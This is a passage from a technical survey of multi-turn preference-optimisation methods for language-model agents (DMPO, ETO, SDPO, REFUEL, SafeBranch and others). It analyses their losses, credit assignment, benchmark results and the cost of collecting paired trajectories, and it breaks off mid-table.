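Suppose every conversation has two turns, with γ close to 1 so that both count about equally. The reference model opens with A or B half the time each. Any second reply after A earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β = 1. Under the reference model, opening A, opening B, second replies after A and second replies after B each have a 25% share. The formula for d* raises the share of second replies after A to 47.5% and lowers the other three to 17.5% each. No policy can produce this distribution, because each conversation that opens with A has exactly one second reply, so opening A and second replies after A must have equal shares.

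Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may not be attainable for an arbitrary reward, because each new history is built from the previous one. They call their loss "a good approximation" and say it is exact in many cases, but they don't specify which.

We can identify one such case. Since a history contains its whole past, the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures reduces to

KL(d^π ‖ d^ref) = Σ_t φ(t, T) × (average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at turn t)

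DMPO's constraint is therefore the usual penalty with more weight on early turns. If answers are fixed and both trajectories have the same length, the values of successive histories cancel as they do for M-DPO, and the loss leads to the best attainable policy. In the example, that policy opens with A 62% of the time. The argument fails for trajectories of different lengths, because the weight of each turn then depends on how long the conversation will last.

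This result also weakens the paper's case for the occupancy measure. Agents that only imitate experts suffer from compounding errors, in which a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation and then to further mistakes. Shi and colleagues argue that constraining occupancy teaches the agent to return to the expert's path. That makes sense for a robot that can walk back to the path, but a language agent's history still contains its mistake, so it can never again match the history of an expert who didn't make one.

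### Tests in three simulated environments

Shi and colleagues took their tasks and most of their set-up from Song and colleagues. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description, and its reward depends on how well the purchase matches. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out elementary science experiments and earns credit for each subgoal. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks described in text and gets a reward of 1 or 0. Expert trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld.

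The DMPO experiments used two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each fine-tuned on expert trajectories. Each model then attempted the training tasks. Its attempts became the rejected trajectories, and the experts' trajectories were the preferred ones. Some attempts repeated the same action or contained meaningless words. The "noisy" setting used these as the rejected trajectories, and the "clean" setting excluded them.

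The table gives average rewards in the noisy setting, over three random seeds. "Unseen" tasks differ in kind from the training tasks.

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama-2, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
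| Mistral, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference was on ALFWorld's seen tasks, where it scored 0.041 lower. Its average gain over all ten is about 0.006. Each test set has between 134 and 241 tasks, so several of these differences amount to one or two tasks.

DMPO also had more settings to tune than DPO, which has no γ. The team tried nine values of β and ten of γ, which gives up to 90 combinations. Their breakdown of the data lists only training and test tasks, with no separate set for choosing between settings.

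Llama-2's ALFWorld results look poor with both losses. Song and colleagues report 0.600 on seen tasks and 0.672 on unseen ones for the same model after fine-tuning on expert trajectories alone. Either training against noisy failures made the model worse, or Shi and colleagues started from a weaker version of it.

With clean failures, they compared DMPO with ETO using Llama-2:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
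|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Both methods clearly improved on fine-tuning. DMPO's lead over ETO is only 0.003 on WebShop and 0.006 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, with spreads of 0.002 to 0.003 between seeds. Its lead on seen ScienceWorld tasks is larger, at 0.039, but depends on Shi and colleagues' rerun of ETO. Song and colleagues originally reported ETO scores of 0.738 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0.650 on unseen ones, both higher than DMPO's. Their WebShop score of 0.674 was lower than DMPO's.

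The paper says every fine-tuning method beat the untrained model by at least 49%, but a misplaced decimal point makes that figure far too low. The paper lists untrained Llama-2's ScienceWorld scores as 0.380 and 0.310, while Song and colleagues reported 3.8 and 3.1 out of 100, or 0.038 and 0.031.

Cleaning the data seems to have helped more than changing the loss. On WebShop, replacing DPO with DMPO in the noisy setting raised the score by 0.025, and removing the noisy failures raised DMPO's score by another 0.035. ETO, which uses the DPO loss on clean failures, scored 0.057 higher than DPO in the noisy setting. This comparison is less exact because ETO can also collect new failures between rounds.

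### Discounting and the length of failures

Shi and colleagues varied the discount factor γ on WebShop. Both models did best with a smaller γ when the failures were noisy and a larger one when they were clean. This fits their explanation that discounting reduces the influence of late turns full of repeated actions, but also loses useful information when the late turns are worth learning from.

They also sorted Mistral's noisy ScienceWorld failures into three groups by length and trained on the same number of pairs from each. DPO's performance fell quickly as the failures became longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. This is the best evidence that DMPO solves a practical problem. If every turn has equal weight, repeating a useless action twenty times adds twenty similar terms to the margin. Training can then reduce the loss by making that action less likely, without teaching the policy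 much about the task.

Shi and colleagues attribute the result to length normalisation. But longer failures also contain more noise, and DMPO's discounting gives late turns less weight. They didn't test normalisation and discounting separately, so either could explain it.

One example illustrates why early turns may matter. Asked for green velvet dining chairs under $200, the DPO agent left the price out of its first line of reasoning, bought chairs over the limit, and received a reward of 0.33. The DMPO agent mentioned the price at once and earned the full reward of 1, although it later mistakenly described a $173.99 set as slightly over budget.

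The team also tested the trained agents on ordinary chat, using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. DMPO models beat DPO models more often than they lost, especially on the second question, where those trained on ScienceWorld won 28.8% of comparisons and lost 12.5%. Between 54% and 80% of comparisons were ties.

### Later comparisons

Ma and colleagues compared the DMPO and ETO losses on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which models play characters with private goals, such as getting a good price in a negotiation. They trained models with each loss on the same pairs of conversations and had GPT-4o rate how well each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10.

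| Model and partner | Fine-tuning only | ETO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, talking to itself | 7.81 | 8.29 | 8.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, talking to GPT-4o | 7.53 | 8.02 | 8.00 |
| Mistral-v0.3, talking to itself | 7.89 | 8.30 | 8.34 |
| Mistral-v0.3, talking to GPT-4o | 7.60 | 7.94 | 7.97 |

DMPO and ETO are practically tied. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, but any large advantage for DMPO should still have been visible. They may not have used the original loss, because their paper prints the turn weight without the factor γ^t. With γ = 0.5 and three turns, that version gives weights of 1, 0.86 and 0.57, which are much closer to ETO's equal weights than those of the original loss.

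*LiteCoder-Terminal* applied DMPO to a 4-billion-parameter command-line agent. The agent made two attempts at each of 602 tasks, and the team kept the pairs in which one attempt passed more of the automatic checks. DMPO raised the average success rate on three benchmarks from 13.66% to 14.49%. Scores rose 1.3 points on Terminal Bench 2.0 and 1.5 on Terminal Bench Pro but fell 0.3 on Terminal Bench 1.0. The gain on Terminal Bench 2.0 is smaller than the fine-tuned model's 1.8-point spread over four runs. The team didn't train a version with plain DPO, so it's unclear whether DMPO's weights helped.

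Differences this small are hard to interpret because training on whole trajectories can be erratic. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) tested ETO on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. ETO's success rate with a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 20.9%, and the standard deviation was 11.8 points.

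## Comparing whole conversations, segments or single turns

M-DPO gives every turn the same weight and DMPO weights turns by position, so neither loss depends on which reply made a conversation fail. If a judge prefers one ten-turn conversation to another, training pushes up the probability of every reply in the preferred conversation and pushes down the probability of every reply in the other, whatever the quality of each reply. In reinforcement learning, working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

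In the failed kettle conversation, only the second reply, the refusal, was a mistake. With M-DPO and β = 0.1, training still begins by pushing down the log-probabilities of the opening question, the refusal and the final apology with the same strength, 0.05. The successful conversation opened with the same question, so its upward push cancels the downward push on that reply if the wording is identical. The successful conversation has no apology, so it has no matching push to cancel the one on that reply.

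More data helps with the question. If one wording of it appears in 100 pairs, in the winner or the loser by chance, most of the pushes cancel and leave a typical surplus of about 10 in one direction. A mistake that always loses gets all 100 pushes in the same direction. Apologies are a harder case because they follow mistakes and so appear mostly in losing conversations. Training may therefore make the model less likely to apologise after an error, unless the data also contains pairs where both conversations went wrong and the one with the better recovery won.

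### What each unit holds fixed

One way to assign credit more precisely is to compare something smaller than a conversation.

| Unit of comparison | What both sides share | Replies in the loss | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | The opening prompt | All of them | Which reply made the difference |
| Segments around an error | The history up to the error | Those from the error to the end of the segment | Which reply within the segment made the difference |
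| Single turns | The whole history before the turn | One on each side | Later consequences, unless the judge allows for them |

Segment-level DPO comes from *SDPO*, in which Kong, Ma and colleagues trained models to play characters with private goals. They start with a conversation that went badly and have GPT-4o pick the turn where the character went wrong. They return to the history just before that turn, sample several new continuations and keep the best. GPT-4o then marks the part of the better conversation that made the difference, which becomes the preferred segment. The rejected segment is the same number of turns from the original conversation, starting at the error. The loss has the same form as M-DPO's but sums log-ratios only within the two segments.

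In the kettle example, the shared history would end with the customer's order number. The preferred segment could be the database query and the refund, and the rejected one the refusal and the apology. The loss would then exclude the opening question but still include the apology.

If each segment is one turn long, the loss becomes the original DPO loss with the history s_t as the prompt. Both replies follow the same history, so log Z(s_t) cancels and lucky or unlucky answers earlier in the conversation can't affect the comparison.

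The judge still has to account for what happens later. In Xiong and colleagues' derivation, a reply before the last turn is worth Q(s_t, a_t), the average value of the states it can lead to. Single-turn DPO finds the best policy only if people's preferences follow Q. Suppose querying the database has a Q of 0.9, because it usually ends in a refund, and refusing has a Q of 0.1. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model with these Q values prefers the query 69% of the time. A judge who reads only the two replies might prefer the refusal, because it answers the customer while the query gives her nothing yet, and DPO would then train the model to refuse.

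When the environment's answers are fixed, the values of the histories between a segment's start and end cancel, as they do over a whole conversation. Under the best policy, the segment's total implicit reward is then the rewards earned in it, plus the value at its end, minus the value at its start. Both segments start from the same history, so the label should reflect the rewards earned in each segment and how promising each conversation looks when its segment ends. A label based on the final result also depends on replies that the loss leaves out.

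This cancellation works even if the two segments differ in length. Kong and colleagues make them equally long so that the partition function cancels in their own derivation, which has a constant term for every turn.

### Continuing from a branch

A direct way to estimate the consequences of a reply is to continue the conversation and see how it ends. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build their method, REFUEL, on this idea in *Regressing the Relative Future*. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two replies, a and a′, to the same history and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model supplies the total future rewards, R and R′. In the notation used here, REFUEL minimises

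L = (β log(π_θ(a | s_t) / π_old(a | s_t)) − β log(π_θ(a′ | s_t) / π_old(a′ | s_t)) − (R − R′))²

Here π_old is the policy that generated the conversations. It replaces the reference model, and each round of training uses a newer π_old.

REFUEL fits the size of the difference in reward between two replies, whereas DPO uses only which reply did better. This matters when each reply is continued only once. Suppose one reply leads to success 90% of the time and the other 10%, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The observed difference is 1 in 81% of pairs, 0 in 18% and −1 in 1%. The average is 0.8, which is the true difference in expected reward, and REFUEL's squared loss is lowest when the predicted difference equals that average.

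If we drop the ties and use the results as DPO labels, the better reply wins 81 of every 82 comparisons. DPO then trains the policy toward a margin of log 81, or about 4.4. With the same β, this moves the policy much further than training toward the true difference of 0.8 would.

REFUEL also trains on conversations that the policy conducts itself. In a fixed dataset, another model may have written the earlier turns, so a policy can learn good replies to those histories and still do badly with the histories it produces. In tests with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user, REFUEL beat DPO, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 trained with REFUEL outperformed Llama-3.1-70B itself in long conversations. REFUEL differs from ordinary DPO in both its loss and its data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the branching contributed.

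Branches can also supply labels for ordinary DPO. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to guide GPT-4o through puzzles and calculations. In each round, the Llama model receives GPT-4o's latest answer and either accepts it or prompts GPT-4o to write code or reason in text.

Chen and colleagues first encountered the credit problem in supervised fine-tuning. Some successful conversations started with code, while others started with text and switched to code later. A model that imitates both doesn't learn that code was the better first choice. They partly addressed this by doubling the weight of the last two rounds.

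For DPO, the guide wrote two or three alternative instructions at each point, which produced a tree of conversations. A conversation that ends in round i scores 15 − i if the answer is correct and −i if it isn't. An earlier instruction gets the average score of the instructions that directly follow it.

For example, suppose the guide's first instruction is to use code, and its two continuations both end in round 2, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong one. They score 13 and −2, so the instruction scores their average, 5.5. If the alternative is to reason in text and both of its continuations end in round 2 with wrong answers, it scores −2. The gap is 7.5. Chen and colleagues keep pairs with a gap above 2, so the first instruction becomes the preferred reply and the second the rejected one. They also require at least one score in each pair to be positive. Otherwise a wrong answer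 in round 2 would score higher than a wrong answer in round 5, and the guide could learn to give up early.

Two continuations per instruction give only a rough estimate. Suppose both first instructions really led to a correct answer half the time, and that the correct answers always came in round 2. Their scores would still differ in 62.5% of cases, each producing a preference between two equally good instructions. These false preferences would favor each instruction equally often, so they would tend to balance out over many pairs but still add noise.

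With 5,500 pairs, DPO raised the average score from 79.1 to 86.4 across 37 types of task, where 100 would mean matching the best method on every task. On the nine types left out of the guide's training, the average rose from 76.2 to 81.3. The same-history pairs helped, but Chen and colleagues didn't train a guide on pairs of whole conversations, so their results can't show which kind of pair works better.

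### Judging whole conversations without a reward

Training can adjust a different unit from the one people judge. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collect preferences between whole conversations and use them to improve the policy turn by turn. They also don't assume the hidden reward of the Bradley-Terry model.

A hidden reward scores all conversations on one scale, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 60% of judges prefer conversation A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This can happen when judges care about different things, such as speed, politeness and detail. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

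Shani and colleagues instead train a model that reads two conversations and predicts which one a judge would prefer. They then look for a policy whose conversations win at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy. If a policy always produces A, an opponent that always produces C beats it 70% of the time. A policy that produces each of the three conversations equally often wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. When both opponents use this policy, neither can do better by changing, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. The method also penalises distance from a reference model, which shifts the equilibrium. Shani and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to this shifted equilibrium if the policy can store separate probabilities for every history, which a neural network can't do exactly.

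Methods that compare whole conversations can assign credit to individual replies by estimating how likely the finished conversation is to win the comparison if the policy gives a certain reply now and then continues as usual. This estimate serves as the Q-value in reinforcement learning. Training makes replies with above-average estimates more likely. A single verdict on two whole conversations can therefore affect each reply differently, even though no judge evaluates individual turns.

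In a simulated lesson where a teacher model explains a topic to a student model, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) did better than the standard RLHF methods it was compared with. In another task with a known true reward, MTPO trained only on preferences but performed as well as reinforcement learning on the reward itself. However, MTPO is a form of reinforcement learning, so it lacks much of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

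### Evidence from dialogue

Kong and colleagues give the closest comparison of segments with whole conversations in dialogue. ETO, DMPO and SDPO all used the same pairs of conversations, but SDPO trained only on selected segments. When Llama-3.1-8B conversed with itself, its average goal score was about 8.6 out of 10 with SDPO and 8.3 with the other two methods. When it conversed with GPT-4o, the scores were about 8.1 with SDPO and 8.0 with the others. The gap in self-chat is large compared with the 0.01 between ETO and DMPO, but the gap with GPT-4o is small for a test that the team ran only once. GPT-4o also picked the errors, marked the segments and graded the results, so SDPO may partly have trained the model to produce replies that GPT-4o rates highly.

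In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) train tool-using assistants to ask for information a tool needs when the user leaves it out, and to decline to call a tool when none fits the request. They automatically build pairs of correct and incorrect dialogues for these cases and train on them with a modified DPO loss. They report 94.8% for gathering missing information and 91% for rejecting unsuitable tool calls, which they describe as approaching GPT-4o's performance.

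These pairs compare whole dialogues, but they avoid much of the credit problem because the team builds each pair around a known decision. If the main difference between two dialogues is whether the assistant asked for a missing date, the label mostly affects that choice. Pairing two random attempts at a task doesn't control how they differ.

*Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes GOPO, a customer service system that divides each turn between two models. An expert model chooses up to five skills from a fixed list, and a second model writes a reply that follows them. The expert's reward depends on how well its ordered list of skills matches a reference list prepared in advance, and GPT-4 scores the reply. Despite its name, GOPO uses policy gradients, a standard form of reinforcement learning,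 instead of a pairwise DPO loss.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a shop dataset called Mgshop, GOPO scored 0.924 on a measure that rewards completing the key tasks in few turns, compared with 0.858 for PPO and 0.836 for supervised fine-tuning. Removing the expert from a 14-billion-parameter version lowered the score from 0.948 to 0.937 on Mgshop and from 0.851 to 0.802 on another shop's data. The results suggest that separate feedback on strategy is useful in customer service. Xu and colleagues didn't test pairs of turns or pairs of conversations, so the results don't show which would work better.

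### Same history against separate attempts

The most direct test of which unit to compare is *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). It trained Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images and text, to complete chores as a simulated household robot without creating hazards. In one task, the robot has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel. The model proposes wiping the fan while it is still running, but the safe choice is to turn it off first.

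To make a pair, the system first detects a violation using the benchmark's safety rules. Some rules check each action before the robot carries it out, and others check for hazards that remain after the task, such as a tap left running. GPT-4o explains the problem and, if the hazard shows up only at the end, identifies the step that caused it. The simulator returns to that step, and the model tries again with GPT-4o's advice in its prompt. If the new action passes a quality check, it becomes the preferred reply and the original action becomes the rejected one. Before training, Lee and colleagues remove the advice so that both actions follow the same history.

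They compared this with DPO on safe and unsafe attempts from separate runs, using the same amount of data. In one version, both attempts had to complete the task, so that safety would be the main difference between them. They used the ordinary DPO loss for the same-history pairs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed at all and the percentage completed safely, on 32 evaluation tasks and on a larger set with unfamiliar target objects.

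| Training | Evaluation tasks, completed | Evaluation tasks, completed safely | New objects, completed | New objects, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 3.1 | 80.3 | 4.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe actions | 59.4 | 21.9 | 75.5 | 43.4 |
| DPO, separate attempts | 65.6 | 0.0 | 74.8 | 7.5 |
| DPO, separate attempts that both completed the task | 59.4 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.3 |
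| DPO, same-history pairs | 59.4 | 28.1 | 69.4 | 46.9 |

Training on preference pairs from separate attempts hardly changed the model's safety. Training on pairs with the same history raised the number of evaluation tasks it completed safely from one to nine out of 32. The same-history version began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, but the model completed eight tasks safely without it, so the fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of pairs.

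Supervised fine-tuning on safe actions, without rejected ones for comparison, still produced most of the improvement. It reached seven tasks, two fewer than DPO on same-history pairs. On a third test set, with distracting objects added to the rooms, the rates of safe completion were even closer, at 34.7% for fine-tuning and 35.5% for DPO. DPO had a clearer advantage there in the share of safety conditions met, at 58.9% against 39.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the right action at the right moment, with the rejected action adding less.

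The nine-to-nothing result is striking but comes from a small experiment. Lee and colleagues trained each version once and chose the best checkpoint using the same 32 tasks they report results on. The same-history run completed nine of those tasks safely after 30 training steps but only about five after 50. Safety also suits this method unusually well because a single action can cause a violation. By contrast, a customer might lose patience after several slightly unhelpful replies, leaving no single step to return to.

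Their experiment also shows that the shared history in training has to match what the model will be given in use. When the team left GPT-4o's advice in the training prompts but removed it for testing, the rate of safe completion fell from 28.1% to 13.8%. In the fan task, the model's reasoning referred to advice that was no longer in its prompt.

Going back to an earlier step isn't always possible. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, instead look for similar steps in separate attempts. An agent attempts each question four times, and they pair the best attempt with the worst. A matching procedure goes through both in order and links steps with similar actions, tools and memory. The loss combines the usual DPO comparison of the two whole attempts with one for each linked pair of steps.

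Without DPO, an agent using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 17.2% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and 16.7% on a set of competition maths problems. DPO on whole trajectories raised these scores to 21.3% and 30.0%, and adding the step comparisons raised them to 36.2% and 43.3%. Giving less weight to steps the model already ranks correctly raised them again, to 41.7% and 50.0%.

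These are large gains, but better credit assignment may not be the cause. The label for each pair of steps still comes from the result of the whole attempt, so a good step in the losing attempt is rejected. The linked steps also follow different histories, so their partition functions don't cancel. Truong and colleagues list a β of 0.001. If the step loss uses that value, the log-ratios of two steps would have to differ by 1,000 to produce a margin of 1. Nearly every pair would keep the same weight, and the step comparisons would push most replies in much the same direction as the trajectory loss. That makes the size of the improvement hard to explain.

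Matching steps is even harder when the two sides of a preference pair deliberately follow different steps. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a phone for people with different attitudes to privacy. Annotators carried out 151 tasks twice, once as a user who puts privacy first and once as a user who wants convenience. The privacy-first version might include extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out.

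The team lines up the two versions by adding "no_action" placeholders to the shorter one, then compares them position by position. Their loss, TIPO, gives more weight to positions where the two actions differ in how well they suit the user's attitude. It excludes positions where the preferred action is a placeholder.

DPO does not require the placeholders, since M-DPO already accepts trajectories of different lengths. Comparing actions position by position is also unjustified after the routes split. Lin and colleagues write the loss as if both actions follow the same context, but by then the two phones may show different screens.

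The main measure, compliance, is how much of the behaviour expected for each type of user the agent reproduces. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 31.9 after DPO and 46.2 after TIPO. Compliance alone can mislead, because the model scored 40.7 before any training by choosing convenience for almost everyone. A second measure counts behaviour that suits the other type of user, so lower scores are better. On this measure, the model scored 83.7 before training, 30.7 after DPO and 22.7 after TIPO.

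Most of the gain over DPO depended on using both changes. The weighting alone brought compliance to 38.9, and ignoring the placeholders alone brought it to 35.5. The test set was small. The agent clearly behaved differently for the two users in 59.3% of tasks with DPO and 66.7% with TIPO, which match 16 and 18 tasks out of 27. The study is therefore modest evidence for concentrating on the steps that express a preference, and the placeholders may have weakened its DPO baseline.

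*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also recommends per-step pairs, as part of a four-week plan for building an agent that uses websites. The first week is supervised fine-tuning, and the second is DPO on pairs of single steps, labeled by a guardrail, which is an automatic check on the agent's actions. The agent moves on only if it passes the guardrail more often than the fine-tuned model did. The plan gives no measured result for this stage, so it is one practitioner's recommendation rather than a test of whether single steps are a good unit to compare. The third week switches to reinforcement learning in a test browser, where the agent has to complete more of its tasks, which passing a check on each step doesn't guarantee.

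## How paired trajectories are collected and what they cost

Every loss for whole trajectories compares two attempts at the same task. Collecting both is easy for single replies, because a model can answer one prompt twice in a few seconds. It is harder for conversations, because the customer, website or database has to respond again from the same point as before.

### What makes a valid pair

M-DPO requires two complete trajectories that start from the same history s_1, so that V(s_1) cancels. One must also rank above the other, so two equally good trajectories can't form a pair.

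Two conversations can open with the same message but differ in hidden facts that affect the outcome. Suppose two customers write that their kettle arrived with a cracked lid, but only one is still within the shop's refund period. The other can't get a refund whatever the model writes. V(s_1) cancels because the messages are identical, but the delivery date becomes part of the luck that M-DPO leaves out. A pair made from these conversations would train the model against a correct refusal. To avoid this, whoever collects the data must give both conversations the same hidden facts as well as the same opening message.

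### Why ordinary logs lack pairs

A shop may log thousands of conversations a day, but each customer has a given conversation only once. A customer who gets her refund has no reason to complain again, and one who doesn't may come back, but by then she is annoyed and knows what the model will ask.

The shop can't replay the log with a different reply either, because her next message answered the reply she received. The log doesn't show what she would have sent if the model had asked for a photo of the lid instead of the order number. Matching her with another customer who had a similar complaint brings back the problem of hidden differences. A chat service can show a user two replies and ask which is better, but the conversation then continues from only one of them, so this gives a pair of single turns. Logs still contain outcomes and ratings for individual conversations, and other methods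 can use these without pairs.

Collecting pairs of whole conversations requires an environment that can restart, a simulated user, or a person willing to continue two conversations. Public datasets offer limited help. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes preference datasets as relatively scarce because they cost much more than demonstrations. OASST1, one of the main preference datasets it lists, stores conversations as trees, so several continuations can share a history.

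### Simulated users

WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld are programs, so an agent can restart any task in them. For conversations, developers can replace the customer with a language model that has a role, a goal and some private facts. For the kettle complaint, the model's instructions might include the order number and delivery date, which it should reveal only if asked. Restarting the model with the same instructions lets the agent try the conversation again.

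If the simulator always chooses its most probable next token, the same question should get the same answer, which removes most of the randomness from the comparison. But the policy then learns how only one customer reacts. It is better to vary the customer from task to task and use the same customer for both attempts in a pair.

The ranking's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulation is. Suppose 10% of real customers leave each time the model asks a question, while the simulated customer never leaves. Asking five questions before acting would then lose 41% of real customers but none in the simulation, so DPO on the simulated pairs could easily favour the longer questioning. The shop's logs show how often real customers leave, and developers can adjust the simulator to match.

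Results can also depend on which model plays the other side. In the SOTOPIA tests, SDPO's lead over the other losses shrank when the trained model talked to GPT-4o instead of itself. Both partners were language models, so this comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain in conversations with people.

### Expert trajectories against the model's failures

ETO does not need two good attempts by the model, because an expert supplies one trajectory in each pair. Song and colleagues first fine-tuned an agent on expert trajectories. The agent then attempted each training task once, and they compared its final reward with the expert's. They labeled the trajectory with the higher reward as preferred and discarded pairs with equal rewards. After training on these pairs with DPO, the agent could attempt the tasks again and produce new failures. Each round used the latest policy as the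 new reference model.

The expert trajectories took more work to collect. WebShop and ALFWorld came with a few human trajectories. For WebShop, the team also had GPT-4 explore the site and kept the attempts that earned a reward above 0.7. ScienceWorld has a search program that produces correct solutions. GPT-4 then wrote the reasoning before each action, because the original trajectories had none. The team needed expert trajectories for 6,742 training tasks across the three environments.

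The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the second row, the team fine-tuned the model on both the expert data and the agent's own successful attempts.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning on experts and own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
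| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO did best in every comparison, and its largest gain over fine-tuning on expert trajectories was 12 points, on ScienceWorld's unseen tasks. Training on the agent's failures therefore seems to help in a way that adding more successes doesn't. On ALFWorld, PPO scored far below the model it started from. That run clearly failed, which Song and colleagues attribute to instability, so the table is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

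The team also tried ETO on WebShop without any expert data, by pairing better and worse attempts from the untrained model. The average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised it to 48.4, and then adding ETO raised it to 51.2. Pairs helped once the model could already do the task reasonably well, but they were a poor way to teach it from scratch.

### How many attempts produce a pair

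Without an expert, one can sample several attempts from the current model and pair a success with a failure. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the task gives at least one such pair unless all the attempts succeed or all fail. The probability of getting a pair is therefore

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
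| 5% | 10% | 19% | 40% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 65% | 96% |

Most of the pairs come from tasks that the model solves about half the time. The easiest and hardest tasks contribute few pairs unless the model attempts them many times, so the hardest tasks, where it has the most to learn, may be nearly absent from the data.

A model's average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose a model has a 95% success rate on half of its tasks and 5% on the rest, for an average of 50%. Four attempts per task then produce a pair for only 19% of tasks, compared with 88% if every task had a 50% success rate.

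Stopping as soon as a task has produced both a success and a failure saves some attempts. The expected number is

1 + p / (1 − p) + (1 − p) / p

which is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9 and about 20 at p = 0.05. For comparison, a fixed batch of four attempts per task needs 4.6, 11.6 and 21.6 attempts for each task that gives a pair. If each attempt takes ten turns, collecting pairs from 1,000 tasks in fixed batches requires about 46,000 replies at p = 0.5 and 116,000 at p = 0.9.

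If an expert always succeeds at a task, pairing its trajectory with one attempt by the model gives a usable pair whenever the model fails, which has probability 1 − p. That is 95% for the hardest tasks in the table and 10% for the easiest. Expert data is therefore most useful on the tasks where the model's own attempts are least likely to form a pair.

In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled ten solutions to each of 12,567 questions from the logic dataset LogiQA-v2. The solutions are multi-step arguments that the model writes alone, but the same arithmetic applies to conversations. An average of 6.0 solutions per question were correct, and the team obtained 133,458 pairs, or about 10.6 per question. If every question had been equally hard and the team had paired each correct solution with each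 incorrect one, we would expect about 21.6 pairs per question. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions would explain such a shortfall.

They also paired correct solutions with each other. For a tenth of the questions, they returned to intermediate steps and had the model finish the solution several times. They estimated how promising each step was from the share of correct endings. They trained a reward model on these estimates and used it to rank correct solutions by the quality of their steps.

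Requiring a gap of at least 0.5 between two scores added 27,682 pairs and raised test accuracy from 54.4% to 55.5%. Lowering the required gap to 0.3 added 46,318 pairs instead, but their rankings were unreliable, and accuracy fell to 50.4%, lower than with no extra pairs.

### Letting another model rank the attempts

Many tasks have no automatic check for success, so researchers use a language model as the judge. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinTrace* for agents that answer financial questions by looking up company accounts, share prices and other data. They randomly assigned each question to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce a reference trajectory, and had 8,196 trajectories after cleaning. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on one part of this set, then had these models attempt the questions in the other part.

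Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each attempt with the reference trajectory, with the two presented in random order. Cao and colleagues kept a pair only if the reference won. They say this gives a clean signal, but as a result every preferred trajectory came from a frontier model and every rejected one from the Qwen model under training.

The results differed sharply by size. The table shows final-answer quality, which a judge model scored from 1 to 5, and the share of attempts that ended without an answer.

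| Training | 8B, answer quality | 8B, unfinished | 32B, answer quality | 32B, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.52 | 10.2% | 1.93 | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.35 | 16.3% | 2.71 | 5.8% |

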